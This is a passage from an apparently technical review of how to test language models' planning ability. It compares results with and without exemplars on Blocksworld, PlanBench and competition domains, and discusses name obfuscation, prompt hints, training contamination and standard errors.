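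All of these rest on the idea that much of an exemplar's value has nothing to do with its solution. The classic evidence is *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested 12 models on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 exemplars. Giving the exemplars random answers instead of correct ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences usually lowered it more, by around 3 to 16 points. Showing only the questions or only the answers was about as bad as showing no exemplars, or worse. The models seemed to benefit mainly from seeing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and that each question was followed by an answer.

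Applying this directly to planning would be risky. Min and colleagues didn't test tasks in which the model writes a longer answer, and they point out that an incorrect answer for such a task is hard to construct without also changing what answers look like. In planning, there is also a risk that an exemplar with the wrong plan may still show a useful order of actions, which can give away part of a solution.

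In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried exemplars from a different task. They prompted an early instruction-trained version of GPT-3 with solved examples of multiple-choice common-sense questions, then gave it problems from two mathematics tests. AQUA-RAT was also multiple-choice, while MultiArith required a number.

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
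|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Common-sense exemplars | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| No exemplar, plus "let's think step by step" | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Mathematics exemplars | 39.0% | 88.2% |

Kojima and colleagues conclude that common-sense exemplars helped more when the answer format matched. But the gain was almost the same on both tests, 9.5 points on AQUA-RAT and 9.3 on MultiArith. The two tests differ only when this gain is compared with the gain from mathematics exemplars. The common-sense exemplars produced 57% of that gain on AQUA-RAT and 13% on MultiArith. This is weak evidence about format, because the mathematics exemplars added far more on MultiArith. The common-sense exemplars also contained written reasoning, and asking for reasoning without exemplars worked better on both tests.

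In planning, each replacement can still leak something:

| Replacement | What it can leak | How to limit the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Format-only template | The order of actions, if it uses real ones; the plan's length, if it has a fixed number of lines | Use "(action)" as a placeholder and state that plans vary in length |
| Masked exemplar | The order of actions, if only the block names are blank; the method, if the reasoning remains | Blank out the actions and reasoning as well |
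| Exemplar from another domain | General strategies, such as clearing an obstacle first; the habit of tracking the state | Choose a simple problem and show no reasoning |

Hiding only the block names is the worst of these choices, because an exemplar that reads "unstack xxx from xxx, put down xxx, pick up xxx, stack xxx on xxx" still shows the plan's whole structure. If the actions are masked too, the exemplar is practically a template, and the model may copy the "xxx".

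Templates can also change how much a model reasons. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) uses a template that requires a JSON plan with a name, a list of objects, a reason and a confirmation for every action. The template doesn't reveal the solution, but having to justify each action could affect the plan. The evaluator should therefore use the same template in the prompts with and without exemplars.

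Exemplars from other domains can also mislead, as exemplars of the wrong type of chore seem to have done in AlfWorld. A prompt that contains one isn't zero-shot either, and the score should be labeled accordingly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used exemplars from other domains, but it guarded against bad plans by checking every one with VAL.

Written instructions are the best choice for most tests of instruction-trained models. If a small trial produces many format errors, a format-only template is the fallback.

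### When a second model extracts the plan

Some answers are too irregular for an ordinary parser, so evaluators increasingly use another language model to read them. Because o1-preview didn't always follow formatting instructions, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate its plans into PDDL, then used a short program to remove stray symbols before validation. Earlier models had to produce the right format themselves, so o1-preview's advantage over them may include a few plans that would have failed under the older scoring.

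The bigger worry is that the second model might repair a faulty plan. If the plan goes straight from "unstack C from A" to "pick up B", a translator that knows Blocksworld could insert the missing "put down C". Such repairs are unlikely to explain much of o1-preview's success, because the translator, GPT-4o-mini, solved only 8.8% of the Blocksworld instances without an exemplar, and none in Mystery Blocksworld, where o1-preview solved 52.8%. Repairs would be harder to rule out with a stronger translator.

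Extraction can also lose correct answers. In *LogicSkills* (2026), 98% to 99% of the 100 extractions checked were accurate. The one clear error occurred when a model changed part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version. The same error could occur in planning tests that invite written reasoning, since the reasoning may contain several abandoned drafts.

The second model should only extract the plan. The validator should check whether the plan works, because it gives the same result every time it checks the same plan. In contrast, when La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same set of GPT-5.4's answers three times, the success rate varied by 6 points on Mystery Blocksworld, 10 on Logistics and 12 on a meeting-planning task.

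The best way to prevent repairs is to withhold the problem from the extractor. It should receive the model's answer and the list of allowed action forms, but not the starting state or the goal, and it should be told to copy the final plan without adding, removing or reordering anything. The evaluator can then test it on deliberately broken plans, made for instance by deleting one action from a correct plan or swapping two blocks. If the extractor repairs none of 100 such plans, its true repair rate is probably below 3%.

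## Checking what help remains in a zero-shot test

A model that gets no exemplars may still get help. Names like "stack" suggest what an action does, a comment in the domain file may identify the puzzle, and a checklist may warn of common mistakes. The model may also have trained on thousands of solved problems of the same kind, and an evaluator can't undo that training. All this help is hard to rule out, as one of the strongest planning results so far shows.

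### A test on eight competition domains

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models planning problems in PDDL and checked the plans with VAL. They first posted the study in November 2025, then revised it in 2026 with newer models under the title *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The eight domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 per domain, to avoid problems the models might have seen. The tasks cover about the same range of sizes as the competition's and are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task.

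Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, while the best classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings, Gemini still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 dropped to 152. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, so Gemini roughly matched the best one even without meaningful names.

The first version's results for three models show that totals can leave out a lot. LAMA is a classical planner, and the arrows go from results with ordinary names to results with random names.

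| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 28 | 21 → 12 | 21 → 28 | 19 → 3 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 → 33 | 38 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 10 | 10 → 3 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 0 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 → 28 | 23 → 9 | 27 → 14 |
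| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 → 10 | 6 → 8 | 9 → 5 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 21 | 15 → 7 | 9 → 5 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 → 38 | 30 → 39 | 38 → 34 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 → 21 | 22 → 27 | 16 → 9 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 → 152 | 155 → 146 | 157 → 93 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall after renaming, and the researchers describe it as the only model not severely affected. But it solved 14 fewer tasks in Miconic and 13 fewer in Childsnack, while solving nine more in Spanner and seven more in Blocksworld. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the model attempted each task only once. It also used many more reasoning tokens with random names, so the extra reasoning may have made up for some of the lost information.

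The comparison with LAMA also needs care. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor and must pick up enough spanners on the way. The same team's earlier study, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), points out that picking up the first spanners the worker reaches, one for each nut, gives the shortest plan. A model that infers or recalls this can write the plan without searching. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while LAMA solved only 15. Sokoban has no such simple method, and LAMA solved 21 tasks there to GPT-5's 15.

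### Recognising a domain from its rules

Random names leave the rules unchanged, and the rules can be enough to identify the puzzle. With random names, Blocksworld's *unstack* action might look like this:

```
(:action w4
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (k8 ?x ?y) (m2 ?x) (r5))
  :effect (and (t9 ?x) (m2 ?y)
               (not (k8 ?x ?y)) (not (m2 ?x)) (not (r5))))
```

Someone who knows Blocksworld can decode this. The fact r5 involves no object and becomes false, like "the hand is empty" when the hand lifts a block. The fact k8 connects two objects and also becomes false, while m2 stops being true of the first object and becomes true of the second, as happens when one block is lifted off another and leaves the lower one clear. The other three actions would confirm the guess. The reader can then use any method they remember for Blocksworld, including taking every tower apart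 and rebuilding.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. In those domains, its scores don't show that it can plan with unfamiliar rules, because it may have recalled how to solve the original puzzles.

Gemini's results on the other four domains are better evidence. It lost few tasks there too, which suggests that it can plan nearly as well without familiar names and without knowing which puzzle it is solving. However, a model can use a familiar pattern without mentioning it in its reasoning. Gemini's overall loss of 14 tasks is about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points if we treat the two runs as independent, so the true loss could be zero or as much as 10 points. GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks, or about 15 points, is too large to be due to chance.

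### What a lower score with new names means

A drop in performance after renaming may be a sign of memorisation, but it may also occur because ordinary names help explain the rules. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that nonsense names severely reduced direct planning performance on 100 Blocksworld problems, and suggests that the models had memorised the domain to some extent. But even a person who had never seen Blocksworld would find "stack" easier to work with than "w4".

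The loss can also be gradual. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld instances, without exemplars, and replaced more and more of the action and fact names with meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. With so few instances, the small rise at the end is not meaningful, but the overall decline is probably real.

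The choice of new names matters as well. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared several kinds, also without exemplars. On Blocksworld, the models' success rates were:

| Names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
| Misleading names written by a language model | 55% | 72% |
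| Names from a model trained to make planners fail | 33% | 40% |

Misleading names hurt o4-mini much less than random words did, while DeepSeek-R1 did about equally badly with both. A score on one obfuscated version therefore partly depends on the names the evaluator chose.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the new names meant. It recovered most of the meanings, even for sets of names that had made it fail. In a simple navigation task, it planned well once the researchers put its translations into the problem. So a model can fail an obfuscated test even though it can decode the names and plan. The researchers suggest that the difficulty may be doing both at once.

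An obfuscated score can thus be too high, because the model recognises the puzzle, or too low, because decoding the names interferes with planning. Using several sets of names and reporting the spread of scores helps. The evaluator can also ask the model which known puzzle the rules resemble, but only in a separate conversation, because the question would be a hint during the test.

Older obfuscated tests may also be too easy for current models. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them obfuscated. When a model scores this high, it is hard to tell whether the names helped.

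### Hints in the rest of the prompt

The competition-domain study by Corrêa and colleagues included two exemplars in every prompt, so it did not test zero-shot planning. Each exemplar gave the domain rules, a problem and a full plan. One came from Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and the other from Logistics. In both, the planner picks something up, moves it and sets it down. Transport and Miconic need the same pattern, so the exemplars may have helped more in those two domains than in Sokoban.

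According to the appendix, only the domain's name, its rules and the problem change from task to task, so the exemplars probably kept their ordinary names even when the query's names were random.

The prompt also ended with a four-point checklist, which required the plan to follow the format of the examples, stand between two tags, use only the domain's actions with the right number of objects, and consist of legal actions that reach the goal. These points mostly repeat the output format and the definition of a plan, though they may still prompt a model to check its work. The team's earlier study, in which models wrote code to guide a planning program, used a checklist with more specific warnings based on mistakes the researchers had seen in the models' answers.

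Neither version of the study includes a run without the exemplars or the checklist, and no later work appears to have repeated the 360 tasks without them. Obadinma and Zhu's zero-shot results come from other models and easier problems. It is therefore unknown how many of the tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro would solve zero-shot. An evaluator testing this would have to delete the exemplars and rewrite the checklist, because the checklist's first point refers to the exemplars' format.

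Hints can also remain by accident. The sample prompt for Mystery Blocksworld in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* replaces the action and fact names with labels such as "act1" and "pred7", but the domain file opens with the comment "Blocks planning domain" and names the domain "mystery-blocks". If the tested prompts contained these lines, the model could have recognised Blocksworld from them instead of from its rules. Searching the finished prompts for the original names and words like "block" would find such hints.

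The simplest way to check deliberate hints is to remove them one at a time and rerun the same queries. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) did the reverse on Blocksworld, adding a natural-language prompt to the bare PDDL files. The share of valid plans rose from 65.0% to 80.2% for Claude 3.5 and from 53.3% to 55.0% for GPT-4o, but stayed at 94.0% for DeepSeek-R1. A hint that makes no difference to one model may therefore matter a lot to another, so the check has to cover every model in the comparison.

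Removing hints one at a time can miss hints that overlap. If a comment and the domain's name both identify the puzzle, deleting only one may not change the result, so the evaluator should also run a version with all the hints removed. Some instructions help without giving any information about the problem. For example, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* asks the model to outline its strategy before it writes the plan. Such an instruction can stay in a zero-shot test, as long as the evaluator reports it and uses it in every condition.

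### Solved problems in the training data

The term "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no examples of the task, but people often take it to mean that the task is new to the model. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) shows how misleading this can be. If the training data contains examples of the task, which the paper calls task contamination, the test is no longer truly zero-shot.

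They tested 12 models, the newest from 2023, mainly on classification tasks, and compared them with a simple baseline that always gives the most common answer. The models were much more likely to beat the baseline on datasets released before the models' training data was collected. On tasks with no possibility of contamination, the models rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. Later models are far more capable, so that finding is now of historical interest, but the problem with the term remains.

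Li and Flanigan looked for contamination in four ways, all of which are hard to apply to a puzzle like Blocksworld:

- *Search the training data.* Developers of closed models don't release it, and even in open data a search can miss examples in a different format.
- *Ask the model to produce training examples.* If it produces some, it has probably seen the task, but if it doesn't, that proves little.
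- *Look for answers that match the dataset word for word.* This is suspicious in a long free-form answer. In planning, many small problems have only one shortest plan, so a model that plans well will produce the same text.
- *Compare datasets from before and after the training data was collected.* Blocksworld is decades older than any language model, so it always falls on the "before" side and there is no "after" to compare.

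Planning puzzles have also become more likely to appear in training since then, because puzzles with automatic checkers are convenient for training reasoning models. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers over 100 programs that generate problems in areas such as logic, graphs and games, and check the answers. They can produce a practically unlimited number of problems at adjustable difficulty. *RLVE* (2025) describes similar training environments, each with a difficulty setting that can rise without limit.

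Other projects train directly on planning. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) generated 9,132 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 12 blocks, using PlanBench's framework. It kept 30% for testing, leaving about 6,400 solved problems for training, with the same mix of plan lengths as the test set. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained models on planning with explicit logical reasoning, and its trained GPT-4 produced valid plans for 91%, 59% and 78% of test tasks in three domains.

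Training can provide this kind of help without any human-written solutions. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by trial and error, using a planning program to judge its attempts. The model reached 98% on Blocksworld and 71% on Mystery Blocksworld. It translates problems into PDDL for the program to solve, so these scores don't measure its own planning. But the same kind of training could teach a model to plan in a domain through its own successful attempts, and a search of the training data for human-written exemplars would find none.

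An evaluator therefore can't assume a planning puzzle is new to a model just because the prompt contains no solutions, although none of this establishes what Gemini or GPT-5 trained on.

### How much training exposure can explain

The clearest evidence comes from Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 40,000 solved problems from ten competition domains. They then tested it without an exemplar, giving it only the rules and a new problem. It solved 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from those domains, but none of 500 problems from two domains it had not trained on.

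The first score looks like strong zero-shot planning because every test problem was new, but the model already knew the domains. In unseen domains, it mostly wrote legal actions but looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It had apparently learned to follow action rules in general, but could work towards a goal only in domains it knew.

Renaming might not have exposed this. In another version, the researchers gave each problem its own arbitrary names, introducing them gradually in training and using them throughout the test. The trained model still solved 71.4% of problems from the ten familiar domains and none from the other two. It scored 100% in Blocksworld, compared with 90% for the model trained on ordinary names, but zero in a domain called Maintenance, where the ordinary-names model scored 98%. These domain scores come from single training runs and can be erratic. With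 ordinary names, the Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three rounds of training.

This model's results show that a model can do well on new instances, and even on renamed ones, without any ability to plan in an unfamiliar domain. They don't show that Gemini would also fail on new domains, because a model this small may generalise much less than a leading one. Six of the ten training domains are also among the eight that Corrêa and colleagues used, so it is easy to produce large sets of solved problems for most of their test.

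### Matching the check to the help

Each check rules out one kind of help and leaves others in place:

| Possible help | Check | What can still help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | Several sets of new names | Recognising the puzzle from its rules |
| Comments, checklists and other hints | Remove them one at a time, then all together | Hints that nobody noticed |
| Memory of the test problems | Newly generated instances | Practice on similar problems |
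| Templates learned from small problems | Much larger instances | A remembered method that works at any size |
| A remembered method for the domain | Changed rules or a new domain | Similarity to another known puzzle |

Larger instances are less useful in a zero-shot test than in a test of whether a model learned from exemplars in the prompt. Solving them can show that the model has a general method, but not whether it worked out the method during the test or learned it in training. If the training problems grow harder without limit, they may also include instances as large as those in the test.

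Changing a rule is a more direct check. In ordinary Blocksworld, the table has room for every block, so taking all the towers apart first always works. If the table holds only a few blocks, a model that recalls this method will run out of space, and the validator will reject its plan. The evaluator should use a planning program to confirm that each changed problem has a solution, and choose problems whose shortest plans are as long as before. The model's score may still fall because the new rule makes the search harder, so the evaluator should also read the wrong plans. Plans that ignore the table limit suggest that the model is recalling a method it learned for the ordinary rules.

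An entirely new domain would be even better, but it is difficult to invent one. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* introduces three domains designed not to overlap with any competition domain, though it uses them only to test estimates of difficulty. One of the three is Blocksworld with several tables, in which a robot arm picks blocks up from a table or from other blocks, and places them on a table or stacks them.

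## How scores change when exemplars are removed

Removing the exemplars can raise a planning score, lower it or leave it about the same. In the largest published comparison, six of ten models solved clearly more problems without the exemplar, while one model's score collapsed. In other tests, removing exemplars lowered scores. Most of these results date from 2024 and the models tested are long out of date, so the scores don't show how current models perform, but they still help explain when and why an exemplar matters.

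### Ten models on PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues gave ten models the same 600 Blocksworld instances from PlanBench, once with one exemplar and once without. The table shows how many instances each model solved each time, and the effect of the exemplar in percentage points.

| Model | Solved with one exemplar | Solved without | Exemplar effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76 | 205 | −21.5 | 2.4 |
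| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 | −17.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | −15.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | −11.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | −7.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 143 | −7.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | −0.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 | 53 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | +2.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 68 | 3 | +10.8 | 1.3 |

The standard error measures how much the effect would typically vary if the evaluator drew another 600 instances of the same kind. Let p₁ be the score with the exemplar, p₀ the score without it and n the number of instances. If the two runs are independent, the standard error is

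√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n].

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is largest when both are 50%. With 600 instances, it is then √(0.5/600), or 2.9 points. Chance alone rarely produces an effect of more than two standard errors, so an effect of more than about 6 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Seven of the ten effects pass that test. Six of those are negative, and Gemini 1 Pro's is positive. The effects for GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are all within one standard error of zero. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a one-shot prompt is not a strict improvement on a zero-shot one. This understates the results, because the exemplar lowered scores for most of these models.

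The exemplar may not deserve all the blame, though, since PlanBench's two prompts also differ in their output instructions.

### Using the pairs

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, because both used the same instances. A problem that the model solves under both prompts, or under neither, contributes nothing to the effect. Only the problems whose outcome changed matter. If the model solved b problems only with the exemplar and c only without it, the effect is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

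√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b − c is 17. If success under one prompt were unrelated to success under the other, about 296 problems would change outcome, and the standard error would be 2.9 points, as before. If only 61 changed, with 39 solved only with the exemplar and 22 only without it, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the same effect of 2.8 points would probably be real. Which case is closer to the truth can't be determined from the published totals, so evaluators should publish the result for every instance under both prompts.

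Neither formula accounts for the choice of exemplar. A single exemplar can be unusually helpful or unhelpful, and adding more queries does not average that out. When Zhao and colleagues changed how they picked one Blocksworld exemplar, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score ranged from 25% to 50.7%. That 25.7-point range is much wider than the 7-point effect of the exemplar on the model's PlanBench score. Repeating the one-shot run with a different exemplar each time would show whether the effect comes from exemplars in general or from the particular one used.

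### The same puzzle with misleading names

On Mystery Blocksworld, where "unstack" becomes "feast", the older models did slightly better with the exemplar. Removing it cut GPT-4's solved instances from 26 to 1, Llama 3.1 405B's from 21 to 5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 19 to 0 and Llama 3 70B's from 15 to 0. These drops are too lopsided to be chance. If the exemplar made no difference, all 19 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's changed outcomes would favour it about once in half a million tries. But the drops are tiny, since even GPT-4 solved only 4.3% of instances with the exemplar.

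The reasoning model o1-preview instead did better without the exemplar, solving 317 instances, up from 247 with the exemplar. The exemplar effect was −11.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9.

Of the models tested both with and without the exemplar, only o1-preview had a score high enough to fall. A model that solves nothing without an exemplar can't do worse with one, so the older models' scores can't show whether the exemplar harmed them too. The results therefore don't establish that exemplars help weak models handle strange names and hinder only strong ones.

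o1-preview solved 587 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld instances without an exemplar, but there is no matching result with an exemplar. Cost may be one reason, since at about $42 per 100 instances, each further run of 600 would have cost around $250. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones, but both runs were also zero-shot.

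### Tests in which exemplars help

Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2024), in *Plancraft*, tested models on crafting items in the game Minecraft. The model has an inventory and must move ingredients into the right squares of a grid, or smelt them, to make a target item. It can also look up a recipe, write down a thought, or declare the task impossible. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 65% of the solvable tasks with two exemplars and 53% without. The gain was largest on tasks of medium difficulty:

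| Difficulty | With two exemplars | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 75% |
| Medium | 82% | 57% |
| Hard | 30% | 26% |
| All solvable tasks | 65% | 53% |

The test is small, with 97 solvable tasks and five attempts at each. The standard error of the 12-point difference would be about 3 points if all 485 attempts were independent, and about 7 if repeated attempts at a task always ended the same way. The actual standard error is somewhere between these, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

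Format is unlikely to explain much of the change, because both versions of the prompt list the permitted actions with their exact layout, and the game returns an error message when the model gets one wrong. In both exemplars, however, the player begins by looking up the recipe. Without the exemplars, the model looked up recipes 1.6 times per task instead of 2.4 and declared tasks impossible about twice as often. In a separate comparison, with exemplars throughout, letting the same model search for recipes raised its score from 26% to 67%. So the exemplars may have taught the model to use a tool it already had, which is a useful skill but not quite planning.

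The gains are also clear in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, which tested DeepSeek V3 on 100 problems in each of five domains. One condition had no exemplars, and another retrieved up to 20,000 characters of complete solutions to problems with similar starts and goals. The paper's own method, localized in-context learning (L-ICL), uses much smaller examples. It runs the model on training problems, finds the first illegal action in each plan, and adds a one-line correction to the prompt, such as the list of legal moves from square (3,4).

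| Domain | No exemplars | Retrieved solutions | L-ICL prompt before corrections | L-ICL after 60 training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 0% | 9% | 33% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 0% | 4% | 16% | 21% |
| Sokoban map without boxes | 0% | 10% | 17% | 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 0% | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| Blocksworld with five blocks | 10% | 32% | 48% | 66% |

The difference between the first two columns of scores is the exemplar effect for complete solutions. It is positive everywhere and reaches 22 points on Blocksworld, with a standard error of about 5.5. The L-ICL prompt contains a few example traces even before the corrections, so the third column is not a zero-shot score. The change from the third column to the fourth measures what the corrections add.

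In the grid domains, some of what the corrections add may be information about the map. When the researchers ran L-ICL without a drawing of the grid, the model had to infer the grid's structure from the corrections, and it still reached 63% on the two-room grid. That only makes sense if the walls stay in the same places from training to test, so that a correction for square (3,4) gives the location of a wall in the test grid. Blocksworld has no map, so its rise from 48% to 66% is better evidence that small corrections help a model apply the rules.

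The zero-shot prompt in this study was also weak. DeepSeek V3 scored 45% on Blocksworld when it was simply instructed to alternate between reasoning and acting, which was higher than its score with the retrieved solutions. On Sokoban with a box, though, it scored 0% with that instruction and 15% with the retrieved solutions, so better instructions wouldn't have closed the gap on every task.

### From one exemplar to hundreds

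Adding exemplars doesn't reliably improve plans. Bohnet and colleagues increased the number from one to several hundred and found that the effect depended on both the model and the domain. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 Turbo kept improving up to 200 exemplars, while Gemini 1.5 Pro levelled off or got worse after 40. On Logistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving and GPT-4 Turbo got slightly worse. Every model improved on Mini-Grid, in which a robot moves between rooms, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77% with 400 exemplars. On trip planning and calendar scheduling, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved at first and then declined.

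The difficulty of the exemplars mattered as well. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on Blocksworld problems with eight or nine blocks were as follows:

| Blocks in the exemplars | 1 exemplar | 70 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 25.6% | 36.3% |
| 8 or 9 | 20.3% | 18.4% |

Scores on hard problems improved when the prompt included seventy easy exemplars, but not when it included seventy hard ones. The hard exemplars are also longer, and the study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

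All of these curves start at one exemplar, so they don't show how scores change when the last exemplar is removed. A zero-shot point would also be hard to interpret, because the prompts don't explain what the actions do and only the exemplars convey the rules. Without them, a model would have to rely on knowledge of the Blocksworld rules from its training. To extend the curves to zero fairly, an evaluator would have to add the rules to every prompt and rerun the series.

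One-shot scores are also sensitive to the prompt's format and wording. On PlanBench's three-block problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30% with one exemplar in English and 60% with one in PDDL. Replacing "My plan is as follows" with a request for plain text without formatting also improved its results. Bohnet and colleagues found that one-shot prompts need careful wording, while prompts with more exemplars are more robust. A negative effect measured with one exemplar may therefore become positive with five or ten.

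### A newer model with reasoning switched off

Paired results for recent models are scarce. The clearest come from *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, on a path-finding puzzle. In the puzzle, several chains of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt gives the far end of one chain, and the model must name the first point on the way there from the centre. All the chains look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the right one along its whole length. The researchers switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so it had to do this without writing out any steps.

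Exemplars considerably improved the model's skill, measured on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. For chains of five points, skill rose from 0.46 without exemplars to 0.82 with them, and for chains of six it rose from 0.19 to 0.63. The longest chains on which the model demonstrably beat guessing had five points without exemplars and seven with them. Exemplars also helped the other language models in the study.

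GPT-5.4 is a current model, but it was tested with its reasoning switched off, which is not how most people use it. Models trained to write out the search step by step handled chains that needed twenty steps of lookahead. Exemplars might add nothing for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched on, or might hurt its performance, as one exemplar did for o1-preview. No published pair of planning scores, with and without exemplars, seems to settle this for the reasoning models of 2026.

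### Why the effect changes sign

Several explanations are on offer, and none of them fits every result.

Gemini 1 Pro fell from 68 solved instances to 3 when the exemplar was removed. The most obvious explanation is that it may have stopped writing plans in the format the scoring software expected. Capable models have scored low for this reason in tests of school mathematics. But losing the format can only lower a zero-shot score, so it can't explain why six other models did better without the exemplar.

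PlanBench's exemplar may have been a poor template for those six. It goes straight from the problem to the finished plan, and a model that would otherwise have reasoned in writing may have copied that format. This explanation is plausible for GPT-4 Turbo and the Llama models, although the zero-shot prompt asks for just the actions, which should also have discouraged reasoning. It is less plausible for o1-preview, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt.

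Bohnet and colleagues report that their models never failed on *stack* and *unstack* at the same step number, which the researchers attribute to a learned correlation between steps and actions. The rules of Blocksworld already require that correlation, because a hand that starts empty must lift a block on every odd step and place it on every even one. A model that had copied nothing would show the same pattern, so the result is not direct evidence of copying.

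Exemplars may also distract the model. An exemplar adds a second set of blocks and a second goal, which the model may confuse with those in the query. This could explain why some many-shot curves decline. Prompt length alone can't explain the drops, since Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving on Logistics as the prompt grew, and Llama 3 70B lost more than 20 points with just one short exemplar.

Unfamiliar names should make exemplars more valuable, because a worked plan shows "feast" and "overcome" in use. The older models' small gains on Mystery Blocksworld fit this. But knowing what the words meant was evidently not enough. When Valmeekam and colleagues added a full translation into ordinary Blocksworld terms to the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10%, compared with about 35% on the original puzzle.

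In these results, a model's strength is a poor predictor of whether exemplars help it. Llama 3 70B was among the weaker models on PlanBench, and the exemplar lowered its score the most. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, gained 12 points from exemplars in Minecraft. GPT-5.4, which is far stronger than either, also gained from exemplars.

Exemplars seem to help when they supply something the rest of the prompt lacks, which would explain most cases. In Minecraft they showed the model when to look up a recipe, and in Bohnet and colleagues' prompts they supplied the rules. PlanBench's prompt already states every rule of Blocksworld, so its exemplar could add little beyond the format and could still mislead the model. This explanation fits GPT-5.4's results on the path-finding puzzle less well, because that puzzle is simple to state in full. The exemplars may have helped the model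 find a method, or only shown it what kind of answer to give.

An evaluator can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost format | State the format in words in both prompts | The zero-shot score recovers |
| Poor template | Add written reasoning to the exemplar | The harm disappears |
| Distraction | Replace the exemplar with an unrelated text of the same length | The score stays low |
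| Unfamiliar names | Add a glossary to both prompts | The exemplar effect shrinks |
| Missing information | Put whatever the exemplar reveals into words | The zero-shot score catches up |

These explanations can also be true together. If an exemplar fixes the format for 15% of the queries and misleads the model on another 15%, the total score stays the same, and an evaluator who looked only at totals would think the exemplar did nothing.

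### What developers advise

The best-known warning against exemplars comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that introduced DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and they recommend a zero-shot prompt that describes the problem directly and specifies the output format. They give no figures for this claim, which concerns the model's performance in general, not planning. Their own results table also includes one reading test, DROP, with three exemplars.

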